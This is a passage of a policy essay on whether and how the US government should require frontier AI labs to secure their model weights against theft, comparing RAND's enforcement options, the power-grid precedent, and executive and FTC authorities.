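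Regulators can reduce this problem by setting a goal and letting companies choose how to meet it. RAND gives the example of a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building. A rule requiring a fence would make little sense on an open campus, but a rule requiring the university to keep intruders out would let it secure the building. An AI lab's goal would be to prevent sophisticated state hackers from reading, copying or altering its model weights. Such a rule stays relevant when better encryption appears, but the inspector has to judge whether a lab's plan would work, which takes more skill than going through a checklist. RAND therefore suggests fixed rules for basic measures and goals for the harder ones.

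Khan points out that an agency can't rewrite binding rules whenever it likes, because the law requires it to ask for public comment and give reasons. This process slows the agency down, but also makes it harder for a company to influence the changes in private.

Another objection is that companies will work on passing the inspection rather than on security, as some already do. Researchers tested the scanning tools used to certify businesses that handle payment cards and found that some missed known weaknesses, so businesses with serious problems got certificates.

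Unchecked promises seem to work even worse, though. The Pentagon at first let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found contractors that didn't use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Health officials likewise found widespread failures once they began auditing medical organizations instead of relying on self-assessments. The best remedy for compliance that exists only on paper is probably to have skilled testers try to steal a dummy file of model weights, because a successful theft would expose a lab's weaknesses even if its paperwork were in order.

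### Start-ups, foreign staff and open research

Sacks mainly objects that audits and similar requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and smaller companies can't. Khan similarly argues that the audits and tests in OpenAI's proposal would act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up that wants to build its first frontier model.

How serious this is depends on where Congress sets the threshold. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has spent so much on computing that it can probably afford to protect the model. Sacks also worries about small custom models, but a threshold that high would exempt them, as long as the law doesn't cover companies that only customize someone else's model.

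He would have a better case against RAND's own example, which would require yearly audits for models trained with as few as 10²³ operations, about a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. A start-up could reach that threshold in a month with about 90 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and there is little point in making it prepare for attacks by organized criminals who can download a better model for free.

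Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose several tests for any government intervention, including that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious labs. A mandate does well on this test because, under the present system, a lab that delays its next model to improve security bears the whole disadvantage itself.

The debate over foreign staff has become more heated since October, when police arrested an OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. Amy Kremer of Humans First, a group that wants stronger oversight of AI, warns that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information.

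The engineer is a Saudi citizen with permanent residence in the United States. Linwei Ding was also a permanent resident, so the deemed-export rule would not have restricted either man. A rule based on nationality can miss the people who cause trouble and shut out thousands of others. A lab can instead restrict access to its weights by job, which also protects it from disloyal Americans.

This reply works for a standard aimed at criminals and ordinary insiders, but less well for SL4 or SL5. Those levels could require vetting similar to that for a security clearance, which the government generally grants only to citizens. A lab that had to vet everyone with access to its best models this way could lose many of its researchers.

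Strict security could also harm open research. A mandate limited to unpublished weights, like the FRONTIER Act's, would avoid most of this harm because developers could still publish their models and papers. But it would not protect other secrets, such as the ones Ding took from Google. If Congress covered research secrets too, it would have to decide which ideas researchers could discuss with colleagues elsewhere, and some of those ideas help other labs make their models safer.

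### Can the government be trusted with this?

The government has trouble protecting its own secrets. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. In an eight-month test, a CISA team got into a federal agency's network. A regulator that collected detailed security plans from every frontier lab would hold information very useful to thieves.

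However, the regulator doesn't need copies of the weights, and its inspectors can read the most sensitive plans at the lab. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the regulator would still need a record of what the inspectors found and whether the lab had fixed it.

A shortage of staff may be a bigger problem. CAISI, the obvious candidate to oversee a standard, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It has no permanent director. The administration has since renamed it CAISSI, where the last two letters stand for "super intelligence." *Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026), an Atlantic Council brief, adds that the government has dissolved the board that reviewed major cyber incidents, and that CISA has backlogs and funding problems.

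More funding would help the government enforce security standards, and it would have few companies to oversee. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs, whereas the federal office that enforces health privacy rules covers more than a million organizations and at one point had only 60 investigators. Khan also suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

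The most worrying objection, raised on both the left and the right, is that officials might use security rules to reward friends and punish critics. The R Street Institute warns that any future administration could use export controls against a lab that "becomes inconvenient," as Commerce did against Anthropic in June. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, objects to letting any president have sole control over AI companies. The James Madison Institute fears that the government could hold models hostage for political concessions. According to the Associated Press, officials recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to the White House. That makes it harder to present the office as neutral.

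But officials already have this power, and they used it against Anthropic without any published security standard. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the center-right American Action Forum, cites the June order as an example of the uncertainty companies and governments face without a clear law. A good statute would make the requirements public, give a lab time to fix problems and let it appeal to a court. A hostile official could still inspect one lab more often than another, but would have to give reasons that a judge could check. A law that let the regulator demand whatever security it considered appropriate would offer much less protection, and could easily be worse than no law.

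### Four ways to enforce a standard

RAND's researchers studied how other American industries enforce security rules, and used what they learned to sketch four approaches for AI:

| Approach | Who has to comply | What happens to a lab that falls short | RAND's rating for security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | Every developer of high-risk models | Deadline to fix the problem, then fines, suspended operations and publicity | High | High |
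| Authorization for federal use | Labs whose models federal agencies use | Loses its authorization | Medium | Medium |
| Industry consortium | Labs that choose to join | Loses its certificate, with publicity | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Nothing | Low | Low |

The lab in the invented example saves $300 million by skipping the security program, so it has little financial reason to comply unless skipping costs it more. A useful way to compare the four approaches is by how much each would make skipping cost.

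Under RAND's version of a government regime, a lab would typically have 30 days to fix a critical failure. After that, it could be fined $10 million plus, for instance, $5 million a day. The fines would reach $300 million after 58 days, but RAND also suggests capping them at a share of annual revenue, such as 2%. For a lab with revenue of $10 billion, the cap would be $200 million, so paying a year's fines would be cheaper than buying the program. The regulator could also suspend the training or release of frontier models, which would probably deter a lab much more than the fines.

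The government could instead refuse to use a lab's models until an accredited assessor had approved its security. This works only if federal business is valuable enough to make labs comply. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth $200 million, and the profit from it would have been smaller, so a lab like the one in the example might give up a contract of that size rather than comply. RAND's model for this approach is FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies. FedRAMP took so long to approve new providers that some agencies used services it hadn't approved.

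A consortium of labs would know the technology well, and labs might follow rules more willingly if they had helped write them. But it could punish a member only by embarrassing or expelling it, and it would have to keep the rules mild enough for labs to join. Its members would also worry about antitrust law. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to ensure that antitrust law doesn't deter competitors from legitimate cooperation on AI security.

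Under self-regulation, the government would write voluntary standards, share intelligence, test labs' defenses and help vet their staff. This would avoid most of the objections to a mandate but do almost nothing to solve the lab's $300 million problem. Free testing would help a little by making the program cheaper.

RAND doesn't recommend one approach for every situation. It thinks government-led regimes and strict standards may be justified if policymakers believe that frontier AI could eventually cause a catastrophe, and that lighter approaches may be enough if they don't. It couldn't establish which kind of regime produces the best security in other industries, because few industries publish the necessary data. Its ratings are informed judgments, based partly on interviews that included relatively few current lab employees.

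### How the power grid got binding rules

The electric grid is RAND's most useful precedent because the industry tried voluntary standards first. In 1965 a power failure that began in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States without electricity. Federal investigators recommended voluntary reliability measures, and the utilities created an organization, now called NERC, to write them.

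NERC had no legal power to make utilities comply with its standards, and some didn't. It eventually asked Congress for that power. In 2003 the grid had its largest blackout, and two years later Congress made the standards mandatory. The industry still drafts them through NERC, but a federal commission approves them, and utilities that break them face penalties.

Congress could let AI labs draft security rules and require a federal agency to approve them, similar to the arrangement for the electric grid's cybersecurity rules. This would partly answer the complaint that officials don't understand the technology. The agency would have to be willing to reject weak drafts. Federal auditors found in 2019 that the grid's rules still omitted some of what a leading standards organization recommended.

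Electric utilities moved from voluntary measures to binding ones only after 40 years and another huge blackout. Unlike a blackout, a theft of model weights could go unnoticed, so Congress can't count on a visible disaster to show that voluntary security has failed. Utilities also had an easier time paying for the rules than AI developers would, since regulators often let them pass such costs on to customers, who couldn't switch to a Chinese competitor as an AI developer's customers could.

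Even mandatory standards can lapse. Congress let the law behind the chemical plant security rules expire in 2023, so CISA can no longer enforce them. An AI lab that expects a federal standard to lapse in the same way might hesitate to rebuild a data center to meet it.

### What a president could do without Congress

On November 30, Tal Feldman, Kevin Xiao and Ibrahim Dagher argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Washington must treat lab security as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to companies as a private business decision.

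A president would have the most freedom over what the executive branch already controls. He could tell intelligence agencies to give threats to AI labs a higher priority, speed up clearances for the labs' security staff, and choose one agency as the labs' main contact. RAND recommends that the government consider all of these. He could also set security conditions for federal purchases. In RAND's plan, the White House budget office would issue a policy, and the officials who write federal contracting rules would turn it into a standard contract clause.

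Imposing a standard on a lab that doesn't sell to the government would be much harder. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes the Defense Production Act and the export rules as among the most promising existing powers, but concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need a new law. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, likewise think the administration can't force labs to submit models for vetting, though it can use existing programs for voluntary testing.

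President Biden's October 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to tell the government, among other things, how they protected their model weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could impose a similar requirement, which would at least inform officials about each lab's defenses. It would not by itself make a lab improve them, and the next president could revoke it just as quickly.

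Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that officials could also use existing law to stop American firms from selling training data to Chinese labs. Better security at the frontier labs would not prevent these transfers, because they are sales rather than thefts.

### What the Federal Trade Commission could do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already used an old consumer protection law against AI companies. In September 2024 it announced five cases over deceptive claims about AI or deceptive uses of it. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The FTC can also demand information from companies without accusing them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they tested companion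 chatbots for harm to children. It could send frontier labs similar questions about how they protect their model weights.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A lab that publicly promised to encrypt its weights but didn't might have deceived its customers. That authority could give some legal force to the security promises in the labs' published frameworks, although the FTC would have to show that a broken promise mattered to customers.

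The FTC has also treated weak security as an unfair practice. In 2015 a federal appeals court let it pursue a case against the hotel company Wyndham, whose poor defenses had allowed hackers to steal guests' payment card details. A case about model weights would be harder to win because the law requires actual or likely substantial injury to consumers, and a stolen model might instead be used to harm a foreign army or a power station.

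Even if the FTC won, it couldn't just order a lab to have good security. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to run a "reasonable" security program, because the order didn't specify what the company had to do. The FTC could avoid this problem by requiring specific controls from RAND's SL3 list. But each order would bind only the company in that case, so the FTC would have to bring a case against each lab or persuade it to settle.
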